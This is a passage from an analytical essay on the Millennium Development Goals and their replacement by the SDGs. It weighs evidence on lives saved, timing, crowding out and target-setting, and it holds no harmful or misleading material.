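The main evidence that progress quickened comes from John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen of Brookings, whose *Change of pace* (2018) compared developing countries' rates of progress before and after 2000. Their earlier working paper, *Change of Pace* (2017), describes the method in more detail and covers up to 154 countries, grouped by their income in 2000.

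The table, from the working paper, shows the average country's yearly progress before and after 2000. For death rates it gives the percentage fall per year, and for the other outcomes the improvement in percentage points. "N.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
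| Child deaths | 2.01 → 4.34 | 3.40 → 3.56 (n.s.) | 1.15 → 3.99 |
| Maternal deaths | 2.10 → 3.35 | 3.18 → 2.85 (n.s.) | 1.75 → 2.77 |
| Primary school completion | 0.54 → 1.73 | 0.70 → 0.86 (n.s.) | 0.34 → 1.60 |
| Undernourishment | 0.37 → 0.79 | 0.24 → 0.55 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| Improved water | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.74 (n.s.) |
| Improved sanitation | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.40 |

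The 1990s were an unusually bad decade for child survival in poor countries, so some of the later acceleration may have been a recovery. But the child death rate in low-income countries as a group also fell faster from 2000 to 2015 (3.7 per cent a year) than over the whole period from 1975 to 2000 (1.7 per cent a year). The number of people receiving AIDS treatment in developing countries rose more than tenfold between 2005 and 2015, to over 15 million.

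The rate of progress on water and sanitation did not generally change. Low-income countries gained about 0.1 percentage points a year more than before, or 1.5 points over 15 years, while progress in middle-income countries slowed slightly. Measures of forest cover and protected land show no systematic improvement either.

These averages count every country equally, so they can differ from what happened to most people. Undernourishment fell faster in the average country, but progress slowed in China and India. McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that 100 to 169 million more people were undernourished in 2015 than would have been if the trends of the 1990s had continued.

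### How many lives

McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that faster progress saved between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They give the breakdown in Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*. The last column of the table below shows what they compared actual deaths with, according to the working paper.

| Deaths from | Lives saved (millions) | Comparison |
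|---|---|---|
| All causes, children under five | 9.7–18.7 | Each country's death rate keeps falling at its earlier pace |
| AIDS | 7.7 | Nobody receives treatment |
| Tuberculosis | 3.2 | Yearly deaths stay at their 2001 level |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.4–0.7 | Each country's death rate keeps falling at its earlier pace |

The estimate for children has a wide range because it depends on which years represent the earlier pace of progress. If a country had 100 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2000 and matched the average low-income country's rates of progress, its death rate would have fallen to about 51 by 2015. At the average pace of 1990–2000, it would have fallen only to 74, so the acceleration would have prevented 23 deaths per 1,000 births. At the pace of 1996–2001, when progress had already picked up, it would have fallen to 62, so the acceleration would have prevented only 11.

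The data from the 1990s were too poor to project earlier trends for AIDS and tuberculosis, so the estimate assumes tuberculosis deaths would have stayed constant and counts every life saved by AIDS drugs. The two diseases account for 10.9 million of the lives saved, about half of the lower total. The tuberculosis assumption is probably cautious, since deaths had been rising in many countries. The AIDS count is more generous. Few people in developing countries had the drugs in 2000, but some would surely have received them by 2015 without any UN goals.

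McArthur has a stake in the question because from early 2002 he managed the UN Millennium Project, the advisory body under Jeffrey Sachs that recommended how to achieve the goals. The working paper discloses this, and it reports weak results for water and hunger that an advocate would be unlikely to choose to publish. McArthur and Rasmussen also state that they did not test what caused the changes. Their figures measure how far outcomes departed from the earlier trend, so it would be wrong to cite them as the number of lives the MDGs saved.

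### Economic growth as the explanation

French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, accepts that child deaths fell faster after 2000 but attributes this to "a coincidental burst of economic growth". French explained the reasoning in an article of the same title for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. If governments and aid agencies had responded to the goals as intended, health spending, vaccination and access to clean water and sanitation should have grown faster, which should have reduced deaths.

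French examined whether health spending and services in 129 developing countries improved faster under the goals, and whether any such gains reduced child deaths. Private health spending, water, sanitation and measles vaccination showed no faster progress. Public health spending and coverage of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine did grow faster, but French found that neither had caused child deaths to fall. Income per person did affect child deaths, and economic growth explained more of their yearly decline than any other factor.

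It is odd that more vaccination would have no effect on child deaths, since the vaccine prevents diseases that kill children. The method may be unable to detect such effects. Statisticians produce many of the yearly figures for poor countries by filling gaps between surveys, which removes much of the year-to-year variation the analysis needs.

French's article also omits mosquito nets, which were central to the campaign against malaria. Malaria caused about 12 per cent of child deaths in the early 2000s. In 2005 McArthur's former project recommended handing out treated nets on a mass scale, and the United States launched a large malaria programme. McArthur and Rasmussen report that malaria deaths fell by 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 5.6 per cent a year from 2005 to 2013. Had the earlier pace continued, about 180,000 more people would have died of malaria in 2013. This is one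 of the few cases in which the goals plausibly led to a specific policy and then to fewer deaths, although estimates of malaria deaths are uncertain.

McArthur and Rasmussen also ask how the same economic growth could have produced such different results for AIDS, child deaths, schooling and water. This is a good objection to the idea that growth explains all of these results, but it is weaker against French's narrower claim about child deaths, because some outcomes may respond to income more than others.

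### When the trends turned

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, examined 19 MDG indicators from 1990 to 2010. For each one, he tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as a possible turning point and kept the year that best fitted the data. If progress on an indicator began to accelerate in 2000 or earlier, the goals could not have caused it, because governments had not yet acted on them.

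Across all developing countries, ten indicators showed no significant change of pace, two slowed and seven accelerated. Six of the seven accelerations began too early for the goals to have caused them: output per worker in 1996, HIV prevalence in 1997, infant deaths and total aid in 1999, and under-five deaths and tuberculosis in 2000. The seventh, in debt payments, began in 2001, around the time rich countries were promising more debt relief. Debt came under Goal 8, the vaguest of the goals, which had no deadlines.

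Friedman's dates are not exact enough to support the argument. When he removed a few countries with an unusually strong influence on the results, most of the turning points moved by a year or two. The turning point for tuberculosis in low-income countries moved across the cut-off, from 1999 to 2001.

McArthur and Rasmussen object to judging the goals by when progress began to speed up. Progress could begin to recover in 1995 from an unusually slow period, then settle after 2000 at a pace never seen before. Friedman's method would date the change to 1995 and treat it as evidence against the goals, even if they had helped to sustain the new pace. McArthur and Rasmussen also object to his use of HIV prevalence, the share of people living with the virus. Treatment keeps infected people alive, so prevalence can stay high while deaths fall sharply.

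Friedman accepts that the goals may have sustained earlier accelerations or prevented slowdowns, but his results make it unlikely that the goals started the improvement in child survival. He suggests that the UN chose many indicators because governments were already working on them. If so, the listed outcomes would have tended to do well after 2000 even without the list.

Kenny and Sumner (2011), in *More Money or More Development*, compared countries with a historical norm instead. They used data from 1970 to 2000 to estimate how an outcome usually changes over ten years from a given starting level. They then compared each country's predicted level in 2008 or 2009 with its actual level. The averages below are weighted by population.

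| Outcome | Predicted | Actual | Countries that beat the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school completion | 76% | 81% | 68% |
| Girls' enrolment relative to boys' | 96% | 98% | 56% |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 54 | 51 | 51% |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 221 | 203 | 33% |

All four outcomes were better than predicted, but most only slightly. For child deaths, the gap between the predicted and actual rates was smaller than later corrections to the data. The UN first put the 2009 rate for developing countries at 66 per 1,000 births and later revised it to 58. With the revised data and a correction to the weighting, McArthur and Rasmussen found a gap about twice as large, with deaths 11 per cent below the prediction.

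### Plans and budgets

Kenny and Sumner found little sign that the goals changed what governments in developing countries did. Health and education spending showed no clear trend as a share of national income. The World Bank's policy scores for low-income countries barely moved between 2005 and 2009, with no region gaining more than 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Domestic decisions mattered more than aid, since low-income countries spent about $41 per person on health and education and received about $7.50 per person in aid for those sectors.

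They found the most convincing causal chain in vaccination. Coverage in low-income countries had stagnated in the 1990s but rose after donors created the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunization, which paid for vaccination programmes. This fits poorly with French's finding that vaccination did not reduce deaths.

*Millennium Development Goals* (Seyedsayamdost, 2018) reviewed the national development plans that 50 countries published after 2005. A draft of the paper, quoted in *Have the MDGs affected developing country policies and spending?* (Green, 2015), reported that 32 of the plans had adopted the goals or adapted them to local conditions. Countries that were poorer or more dependent on aid were more likely to do so. But the countries that had adopted the goals were no more likely than the others to raise their health budgets in the years after the plan. Green, who works for Oxfam,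 concluded that the goals had no apparent influence on government spending.

That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. With 32 countries in one group and 18 in the other, a real difference of 20 percentage points in the likelihood of a budget increase could easily go undetected. The comparison also leaves out how much each budget rose. And the two groups differed from the start, since all the countries that had not adopted the goals were middle-income. A poor country that raised its health budget because of the goals might only have matched an increase that a richer country made without them.

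Health budgets also combine listed and omitted causes. A ministry could move half its mental health staff to malaria without changing its total budget, and Seyedsayamdost's test would not detect the shift. Many of the plans gave little space to maternal health, reproductive health and the environment, so being on the list did not guarantee attention.

### What counts as an effect of the goals

AIDS treatment shows how hard it is to tell what the goals caused. Treatment improved enormously after 2001, so it passes Friedman's test of timing. But the HIV target set in 2001 was to halt and begin to reverse the spread of the virus. The list had no target for treatment at first, so the sharpest acceleration of the period was in something the original targets omitted.

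HIV campaigners had won much of the support for fighting the disease before the list existed, and Kenny and Sumner point out that the US administration behind PEPFAR had "no love for the MDGs". One could still credit the goals with making HIV a global priority, after which donors paid for the drugs. Whether the goals deserve credit for the 7.7 million lives depends on whether PEPFAR would have existed without them, which no statistical analysis of death rates can settle. McArthur and Rasmussen similarly say it is unclear how to define the MDGs as a variable.

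### Why listed outcomes cannot reveal crowding out

These before-and-after comparisons of listed outcomes cannot show whether the list harmed anything else. In the worked example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the bonus raised effort on the listed task by the same amount whether the omitted task suffered (because the tasks were substitutes) or gained (because they were complements). A researcher with data only on the listed task could not tell which had happened.

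Few studies compare listed outcomes with omitted ones. Bisbee and colleagues did so for primary and secondary schooling, and some of the research on HIV funding did so for health services. Kenny and Sumner say they did not analyse whether the goals drew attention from other areas, but they cite a review of 21 donors' policy statements from 2003 to 2007. Human rights were a core priority for 17 of the donors and governance for 15, though neither had a goal. Income poverty and water and sanitation, which were on the list, were core priorities for 13 and 10. The list had not displaced other causes from donors' stated priorities, although statements are a poor guide to spending.

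Friedman seems to be the only researcher to have applied the same test to listed and unlisted outcomes from several fields. His nine unlisted indicators were crop production, food production, foreign investment, household consumption, income from abroad, the size of armed forces, military spending, and lung cancer deaths among men and among women. None slowed after 2000. Household consumption accelerated, and most of the others showed no change.

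Friedman's data are very weak evidence against crowding out. A school or clinic that shifts effort toward the MDGs has no obvious effect on military spending or foreign investment, two of his indicators. The lung cancer data covered only 23 countries, two of them low-income. Friedman chose these indicators because the data existed, and he says they are not ideal. He would have preferred subjects that the UN had considered for the list and rejected, and he also wanted figures on heart disease, child marriage and child labour, but he could not find enough data.

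Even with better data, comparing listed outcomes with omitted ones could overstate the list's benefit. Suppose that listed outcomes had been improving by 2 per cent a year and now improve by 3 per cent, while omitted ones slow from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the list caused both changes, it added 1 percentage point to the annual improvement in listed outcomes. A researcher who treats the omitted outcomes as an unaffected comparison group will count their half-point slowdown as part of the benefit and credit the list with 1.5 points. Each kind of outcome therefore needs its own estimate of what would have happened without the list.

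### What a weak average effect implies

In the Center for Global Development's *Eleven Years Later, Were We Right About the Trouble with the MDGs?* (2015), Kenny saw notably faster progress in reducing child deaths but little evidence that trends had changed for the other health and education targets. He judged the evidence consistent with the goals having been "a marginally positive force", which could still mean millions of lives saved worldwide.

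If the average effect was that small, the average harm was probably small too, since in the worked example the omitted task always loses less effort than the listed task gains. Critics who argue that the MDGs achieved almost nothing and also did widespread damage therefore need a further argument.

The goals could have shifted effort without changing outcomes much. A government may move money and teachers into primary schools, taking resources from omitted services, while the listed outcome barely improves. Narrowing and gaming can have the same result. Weak effects on outcomes are therefore evidence against large harms but do not rule them out. Data on budgets and staff would be more informative.

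An average can also hide strong effects in a minority of countries. If one country in five sped up by a percentage point a year and the rest did not change, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, which could easily go undetected in data this poor. The countries most likely to write the goals into their plans were poor and reliant on aid, and low-income countries also had most of the accelerations. Both facts could simply reflect how far behind those countries were, but we would also expect them if the goals had influenced only some governments.

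Any serious crowding out therefore most likely happened in low-income countries, especially in Africa, and in services that shared nurses, teachers or budgets with child health, AIDS treatment and primary schooling. The water target is much less likely to have caused it, because there is little sign that it drew extra effort.

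## 2002–2015: targets added, then the whole list replaced

The people who drew up the MDGs wanted the list to stay mostly the same, but governments began adding to it within a year. They agreed on a sanitation target in 2002 and four more commitments in 2005, and in 2015 they replaced the whole list. Most of the added causes had spent several years off the list, so the additions give some idea of how much being listed mattered.

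### Sanitation joins water

The Millennium Declaration promised to halve the proportion of people without safe drinking water but set no target for sanitation. *One good decision at the Earth Summit* (Walgate, 2002) quotes Richard Helmer of the World Health Organization as saying that the MDGs had "explicitly excluded" sanitation. Helmer added that the United States considered a sanitation target an unnecessary commitment that nobody could keep.

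At the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in August and September 2002, the European Union and Norway wanted to add a sanitation target with a deadline. Peta (2002), in *Negotiators fail to win US over to sanitation target*, reported that a group of rich countries led by the United States was completely opposed. VOA reported that John Turner, a US assistant secretary of state, told reporters that targets were "no more than lofty rhetoric" without strategies and new resources.

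The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 August* (2002) reports that a small group chaired by Canada could not choose between halving the share of people without sanitation by 2015 and vaguer wording, such as a promise to "undertake a related effort". Ministers then took over the talks and accepted the dated target. They also dropped a proposed target for renewable energy, which the United States and many developing countries had resisted. *The Outcomes of Johannesburg* mentions a suspicion that opponents were using sanitation as a bargaining chip on energy, but reports that there was no evidence of a trade.

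The funding was uncertain. The United States announced $970 million for water projects over three years, but Helmer doubted that much of the money pledged at the summit was new. He estimated that foreign aid made up only about 5 per cent of investment in water and sanitation, so most of the work would fall to national and city governments.

The new target raised sanitation's profile. Langford and Winkler (2013), in *Quantifying Water and Sanitation in Development Cooperation*, suggest that the MDGs may have done more for sanitation than for water, which already had plenty of attention. The UN made 2008 the International Year of Sanitation. African ministers promised separate budget lines for sanitation and aimed to spend 0.5 per cent of national income on it. Even so, sanitation received only about a quarter of the recorded funding for water, sanitation and hygiene, though the records leave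 out much of what households pay for their own toilets.

The world missed the sanitation target by almost 700 million people, according to UNICEF's *Progress on Sanitation and Drinking Water 2015 Assessment and MDG update* (2015). Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein argue that a goal is better judged by whether progress sped up. Sanitation does only slightly better on that test, because McArthur and Rasmussen found that progress sped up a little in low-income countries but slowed in middle-income ones.

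Sanitation also faced a stricter test than water. Cumming, Elliott and colleagues point out that a water source counted if a community had access to it, but a latrine shared between households did not. Langford and Winkler report that 2.1 billion people had gained improved water since 1990 and 1.8 billion improved sanitation, a smaller gap than the headlines suggested.

### Four commitments from 2005

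World leaders met again at the UN in September 2005 and made commitments on employment, reproductive health, HIV treatment and biodiversity. A year later Kofi Annan recommended adding all four to the MDGs. Statisticians settled on indicators in March 2007, and the UN planned to use the new list from its 2008 assessment, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the indicators* (2007). This is why sources date the additions anywhere from 2005 to 2008.

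The sources also disagree about how many targets were added. The UN report counts four. McArthur (2016), in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*, counts three, because the employment target replaced an older one on work for young people. Either way, the total rose from 18 to 21.

| Target | Deadline | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Full and productive employment and decent work for all | None | Growth in output per worker, share of people in work, workers living on less than a dollar a day, share in self-employment or unpaid family work |
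| Universal access to reproductive health | 2015 | Teenage birth rate, antenatal visits, unmet need for family planning |
| Universal access to HIV treatment | 2010 | Share of people with advanced HIV who receive the drugs |
| A significant reduction in the rate of biodiversity loss | 2010 | Protected areas, species threatened with extinction |

By the time the UN began using the list, two of the four deadlines were only two years away.

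Reproductive health was the hardest target to add. Crossette (2005), in *The Millennium Development Goals And Reproductive Health*, names Canada, several European governments, women's organisations, the International Planned Parenthood Federation and the World Bank among those who wanted to strengthen it in the goals. UN officials and most member states did not want to reopen the list. Canada also proposed adding the word "rights" to the summit's passage on reproductive health but found too few allies.

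In December 2005, Crossette concluded that the General Assembly was no longer a major force for reproductive rights. But the summit text had endorsed access to reproductive health care. Officials had built the original list by extracting targets from a text that leaders had already approved, and in 2006 they added a reproductive health target the same way, so nobody had to win a separate vote on changing the MDGs.

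Campaigners had also argued that universal access to sexual and reproductive health services was essential to achieving the goals that governments had already accepted, as in Population Action International's *How Access to Sexual & Reproductive Health Services is Key to the MDGs* (2005). Hulme credits the strength of this kind of evidence and the collapse of the conservative alliance that had kept the subject out in 2000. Yamin and Boulanger (2013), in *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers*, still describe the political opposition as substantial.

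**HIV treatment** had a well-organised lobby, which Fukuda-Parr and colleagues credit with winning the target. According to figures in the United Nations' *Flow of financial resources* (2010), donors' spending on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases grew by about 54 per cent a year from 2002 to 2005 and by about 9 per cent a year over the next three years. The number of people on treatment kept rising steeply until 2015, but the campaign and the funding behind that rise came before the target.

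The **biodiversity** target came from a separate treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members adopted it in 2002. The 2005 summit repeated it. The target was a "significant" reduction in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010, with no number attached, and governments missed the deadline. One of the indicators was the area of land and sea that governments protect, which can grow while the species living there decline.

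Employment had the backing of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which was already running a broad programme on "decent work". The ILO gained a target under Goal 1, which was more prominent than Goal 8, but the target had no number or date.

### When adding a target helps

Rolph van der Hoeven, who wrote the employment study for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' project, found that employment remained neglected after it became a target, overshadowed by the income poverty target. The UN began using the new target in 2008, the year of the global financial crisis, so a later rise in unemployment is weak evidence about the target's effect. The crisis is a weaker excuse for the lack of interest in the target.

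Reproductive health also did poorly, at least at first. Reported donor spending on family planning was lower in 2008 than in 2005, though those years were mostly too early for the target to have had an effect. UNFPA's *Using Data to Analyze Progress in Reproductive Health* (April 2013) still described universal access as the target that "lags farthest behind".

UNFPA took charge of the reproductive health target and built a public database with more than 20 indicators of progress. Health ministries could act on the target by supplying contraceptives and antenatal care, and donors could pay for both. In 2012 a summit in London raised new pledges for family planning. Employment, by contrast, depends on trade, credit, education and the state of the whole economy. No ministry can deliver it by expanding a service, and the ILO mainly sets labour standards and gives advice.

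Earlier water targets suggest the same. In 1977 governments promised water and basic sanitation for everyone by 1990. They missed that target, but Langford and Winkler think it probably sped up progress because it came with a ten-year UN campaign. Governments then moved the date to 2000. Langford and Winkler consider the targets of the 1990s a "paper variety" with little effect, since donors had turned to privatisation. Reported access to water rose by about 16 percentage points in the 1980s and by 6 or 7 points in each of the next two decades. These figures are only suggestive, because the 1980 estimate is poor and the way of measuring access changed.

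A target therefore seems to help most when it joins a campaign that already has money, an organisation in charge and a service to deliver, but such campaigns would probably have made progress anyway. HIV treatment had all three before 2005, so its success is weak evidence that being listed helps. Sanitation is the best evidence that a target had a real effect, and that effect was mainly on attention.

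### How governments made the second list

Work on a successor to the MDGs followed two tracks. On one, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a task team in 2011 with more than 60 UN bodies and other international organisations. It concluded that the MDGs had won support for treating development and poverty as global priorities. In 2012 he also appointed a 27-member High-Level Panel, led by the presidents of Indonesia and Liberia and the British prime minister, David Cameron. The panel's report of May 2013 proposed 12 illustrative goals.

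Governments ran the other track. Colombia, with support from Guatemala, had proposed a set of sustainable development goals in 2011. Governments agreed to the idea in June 2012 at the Rio+20 conference in Rio de Janeiro and gave the drafting to an Open Working Group. So many governments wanted to take part that 70 of them shared the group's 30 seats. The group met from March 2013 to July 2014 under chairs from Kenya and Hungary, heard from campaigners and specialists, and proposed 17 goals with 169 targets. The General Assembly adopted them in September 2015 with few changes.

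This process was very different from the one in 2001, when a few officials merged two lists and published the result as an annex. The difference helps explain the length of the new list. In 2001, the officials could leave out a cause if no government in the room supported it. Nearly every cause had a government supporting it in the Open Working Group, and removing a target meant offending whoever had proposed it.

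### What the new design was meant to fix

Most features of the SDGs correspond to a familiar complaint about the MDGs.

| Complaint about the MDGs | Response in the SDGs |
|---|---|
| They omitted important subjects | Goals on inequality, energy, industry, cities, climate, oceans, and peace and justice, with targets on chronic disease and mental health |
| National averages hid the poorest | A pledge to "leave no one behind", many targets that apply to everyone, and a call for data by income, sex, age, ethnicity, disability and other characteristics |
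| They counted pupils and ignored learning | A target for free, good-quality primary and secondary schooling that leads to "effective learning outcomes" |
| They encouraged separate programmes | A declaration that the goals are "integrated and indivisible", and a target on health coverage for all |
| Donors wrote them for poor countries | Open negotiation among governments, and goals that apply to rich countries too |

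By 2013, good evidence supported the complaint about averages, much of it from sanitation. Langford and Winkler cite a UNICEF finding that the poorest fifth of the world's people had gained nothing from the improvement in sanitation. In India, 166 million people gained access between 1995 and 2008, but hardly any of them were among the poorest 40 per cent. With a target of access for everyone, a government can no longer succeed, at least on paper, by serving only the people who are cheapest to reach.

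Some negotiators followed the critics closely on water. Langford and Winkler had objected that the MDGs omitted hygiene, wastewater and the Declaration's promise of affordable water. They thought affordability could have been measured, because researchers had already compared households' water bills with their incomes in many countries. The SDG targets include safe and affordable drinking water for all, hygiene as well as sanitation, and halving the proportion of wastewater that goes untreated.

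Another complaint was that a single global target treats countries with different starting points unfairly. Ethiopia raised access to sanitation from 3 per cent in 1990 to 21 per cent in 2010. That put it 45th of 79 countries on the MDG measure of progress, but second in a ranking by Edward Anderson and Malcolm Langford that allowed for each country's resources. The SDGs let each government set its own national targets, guided by the global ones. This is fairer to Ethiopia, but also makes it easier for a government to choose a standard it will meet. South Africa had promised universal access to water by 2008 and to sanitation by 2010. According to Langford and Winkler, its government used success on the weaker MDG targets to deflect criticism for falling short of its own.

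The response to separate programmes is the weakest. Declaring the goals indivisible doesn't help a finance minister decide what to do when two of them compete for the same money. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it means treating all 17 goals as complements. Some are, but others will be substitutes wherever staff and budgets are limited.

The 2015 list has two targets on reproductive health. One, under the health goal, covers access to services. The other, under the gender equality goal, includes "reproductive rights", an idea Canada had failed to win support for in 2005. But governments tied those rights to what they had agreed at the conferences in Cairo and Beijing, so on this point the 2015 list returned to the position of the mid-1990s.

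### Short lists and long lists

Supporters of a longer list argued that the MDGs had done harm because the list was so short. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, in *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators*, point out that earlier UN goals had each promoted a single cause, so a goal on smallpox didn't imply that schools were unimportant. The MDGs were the first UN goals to cover development as a whole, so leaving something out implied that it was less important.

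Omissions are also hard to correct. Reproductive health was missing from the first list and took seven years to be added, even with powerful supporters and good data. Causes that lack data may take much longer. Langford and Winkler argue that data are often missing because governments do not count what they do not care about, in which case excluding a cause for lack of data adds to its neglect.

The case for a short list is that governments have limited money and ministers limited attention. John Ruggie, the UN official who drafted much of the Millennium Declaration, wanted goals that people could remember. Both Rio+20 and the High-Level Panel called for a limited number, and Cameron later said he wanted 12 at most. With 169 targets, a government can do what it was going to do anyway and then find targets that match. It is at least obvious when a government has ignored a short list.

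In the worked example from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two tasks are substitutes, with g at 0.5, and the list has a total bonus of 0.5 to divide between them.

| How the list uses the bonus | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| All on the first task | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Split evenly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Splitting the bonus prevents crowding out and produces the same total with less strain on the agent, but the first task gains only 0.17 instead of 0.67. The split is better if the two tasks matter equally, but the short list is better if the first is far more urgent. With 169 targets, each share of the bonus would be tiny.

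This calculation assumes that a longer list attracts no extra support, which is probably too pessimistic. Each added cause brings its own campaigners, which is why the American delegates who helped draft the 1996 list wanted several goals. Nobody measured before 2015 how much total support grows when goals are added.

The history of the MDGs does not clearly support either side. There is little good evidence that omission caused large harm, which weakens the case for listing everything. But employment and hunger got little attention even though both were listed, so even with about 20 targets, some took priority in practice. The same was likely to happen with 169 targets, except that governments and donors would choose the priorities later and less openly than the drafters had in 2001.

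### Criteria for choosing targets and indicators

Fukuda-Parr and Yamin argue that people disagreed about the MDGs partly because they were using one list for several purposes, each of which needs a different kind of target and indicator.

| Use of the list | Suitable targets | Suitable indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Winning public support | Few, memorable and ambitious | Simple numbers that allow comparison between countries |
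| Monitoring progress | Realistic, standing in for broader aims | Figures that statisticians can update often and break down by group |
| Holding governments to account for human rights | Outcomes, laws, budgets and effort | Figures frequent enough to judge a particular administration, broken down by sex, ethnicity and income |
| Planning programmes | Broad, including reforms of policy and institutions | Local data, both numerical and descriptive |

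On this view, the MDGs suited the first use but were a poor fit for the last. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin's other criteria follow from the case studies. An indicator should respond to policy, show differences between groups and avoid rewarding harmful behaviour. A lack of data should count against an indicator but not rule it out, because choosing it may persuade governments to start collecting the data. Some indicators should record whether a law or institution exists, which statistics on outcomes cannot show.

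Governments adopted many of these ideas, though many others besides the Power of Numbers project had asked for them. Data broken down by group became a target. Statisticians accepted dozens of indicators that had no agreed method of measurement in 2016, so missing data no longer kept a subject off the list. Some indicators record laws, such as those against sex discrimination. For hunger, the SDGs added indicators for children's weight relative to their height and for unusual movements in food prices, both close to what Fukuda-Parr and Orr had suggested.

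The SDGs departed most obviously from the project's advice in their target on maternal deaths. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin called the maternal mortality ratio "wholly inappropriate" for monitoring or national planning. Yamin and Boulanger give the example of Afghanistan, where one study estimated 1,640 deaths per 100,000 births in 1980, with a range from 632 to 3,527. The first SDG health target is nonetheless to bring the world ratio below 70. This choice has some merit, since a world figure is less erratic than a national one and a target on deaths is hard to misunderstand.

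Governments also rejected the project's broadest recommendation. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues wanted target lists used for winning support and checking progress, and the development agenda itself written in words, because a list of numbers cannot explain how to change an economy or a legal system. The 2015 agreement opens by calling itself "a plan of action". It surrounds the targets with many pages of principles, but a finance ministry checking its commitments will still turn to the 169 targets.

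## 2015–2026: what the longer list has done

The SDGs have 169 targets, which cover almost every cause that critics said the MDGs left out. But a listed cause can still get no money or attention, so the longer list may only have shifted neglect from omitted causes to listed ones.

### Effects on language, laws and budgets

The broadest evidence on the SDGs' political effects is a review of more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. Its 61 contributors looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions such as ministries and committees.

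Most of the observed changes were in language. Governments referred to the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented progress reports, called Voluntary National Reviews, at the UN forum that monitors the goals. Some governments had also set up coordinating bodies. But apart from some local authorities, there was little sign that governments had moved money because of the goals, and few had passed stricter laws. They tended to pursue the goals that fitted policies they had already chosen. Paraguay adopted its 2030 development plan in 2014, a year before the SDGs, and never merged the two.

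Many of the studies credited the SDGs with any matching change that came after 2015. That method exaggerates the goals' effect, which strengthens the reviewers' finding that they had little. However, the reviewers relied mainly on journal articles in English and had few data on the poorest countries, where the MDGs probably had the most influence.

Shifts in spending are also hard to detect. *Sustainable development goals and indicators*, an article on national budgets, points out that a new road could serve the goals on infrastructure and cities but harm those on climate and land. A finance ministry is largely free to choose how it labels such spending, and can make an unchanged budget appear to serve the goals.

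Companies have the same freedom. The reviewers cite a finding that 70 per cent of chief executives saw the SDGs as a powerful way to frame and speed up their firms' work on sustainability. They also cite warnings about "SDG washing", in which firms describe their ordinary business in the language of the goals.

### Which goals governments choose

Governments agreed in 2015 that all 17 goals were equally important. Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed the Voluntary National Reviews of 19 countries and found that governments favoured some goals over others. The GLOBALGOALS project, which carried out the research, calls this a "de facto goal hierarchy" in its summary, *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020). The summary adds that international organisations can influence which projects go ahead, because they fund parts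 of national plans.

Governments write these reviews themselves for an international audience, so the reviews are better evidence of what governments want to be seen doing than of what they do. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* counted how many of 45 countries addressed each goal in that year's reviews.

| Goals | Countries that addressed each one (of 45) |
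|---|---|
| Health, education, gender equality, peace and justice | 44 |
| Work and economic growth | 43 |
| Poverty, energy, partnerships | 42 |
| Hunger, industry and infrastructure, cities | 41 |
| Water and sanitation, inequality | 40 |
| Climate, life on land | 39 |
| Consumption and production | 37 |
| Oceans | 33 |

Environmental goals and inequality rank lowest, but the differences are small, and landlocked countries have little to report on oceans. The committee also examined individual targets in 35 of the reports and found that governments reported least on environmental targets, developing countries' representation in international institutions, and support for the least developed countries.

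Mentioning a goal takes a government very little effort. Gender equality was among the most widely addressed goals in 2020, yet none of its targets is on track, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

The review of 3,000 studies showed more clearly that rich and poor countries alike mostly put social and economic goals ahead of environmental ones. These priorities matched their long-standing policies, and the list did little to change them. South Africa's electricity plan, adopted four years after the SDGs, still expected coal to supply 59 per cent of the country's power in 2030.

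The worked example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps explain why. Suppose a government values a unit of economic growth at 1 and a unit of environmental protection at 0.6, and the two are substitutes, with g at 0.5. Without a list, it puts 0.93 units of effort into growth and 0.13 into the environment. If a list adds a bonus of 0.25 per unit to each, these rise to 1.10 and 0.30. The gap between them is still 0.80, because giving every goal the same weight does not offset the government's own preference for growth.

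### Listed but hard to see

Even when a target is on the list, it may be impossible to tell whether governments are meeting it. The UN's expert group on indicators sorts them into three tiers. Tier I indicators have an agreed method and regular data from at least half of the relevant countries in every region, covering at least half of the population. Tier II indicators have an agreed method but too little data, and Tier III indicators have no agreed method. The figures below come from the group and, for 2019, from the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019).

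| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 |

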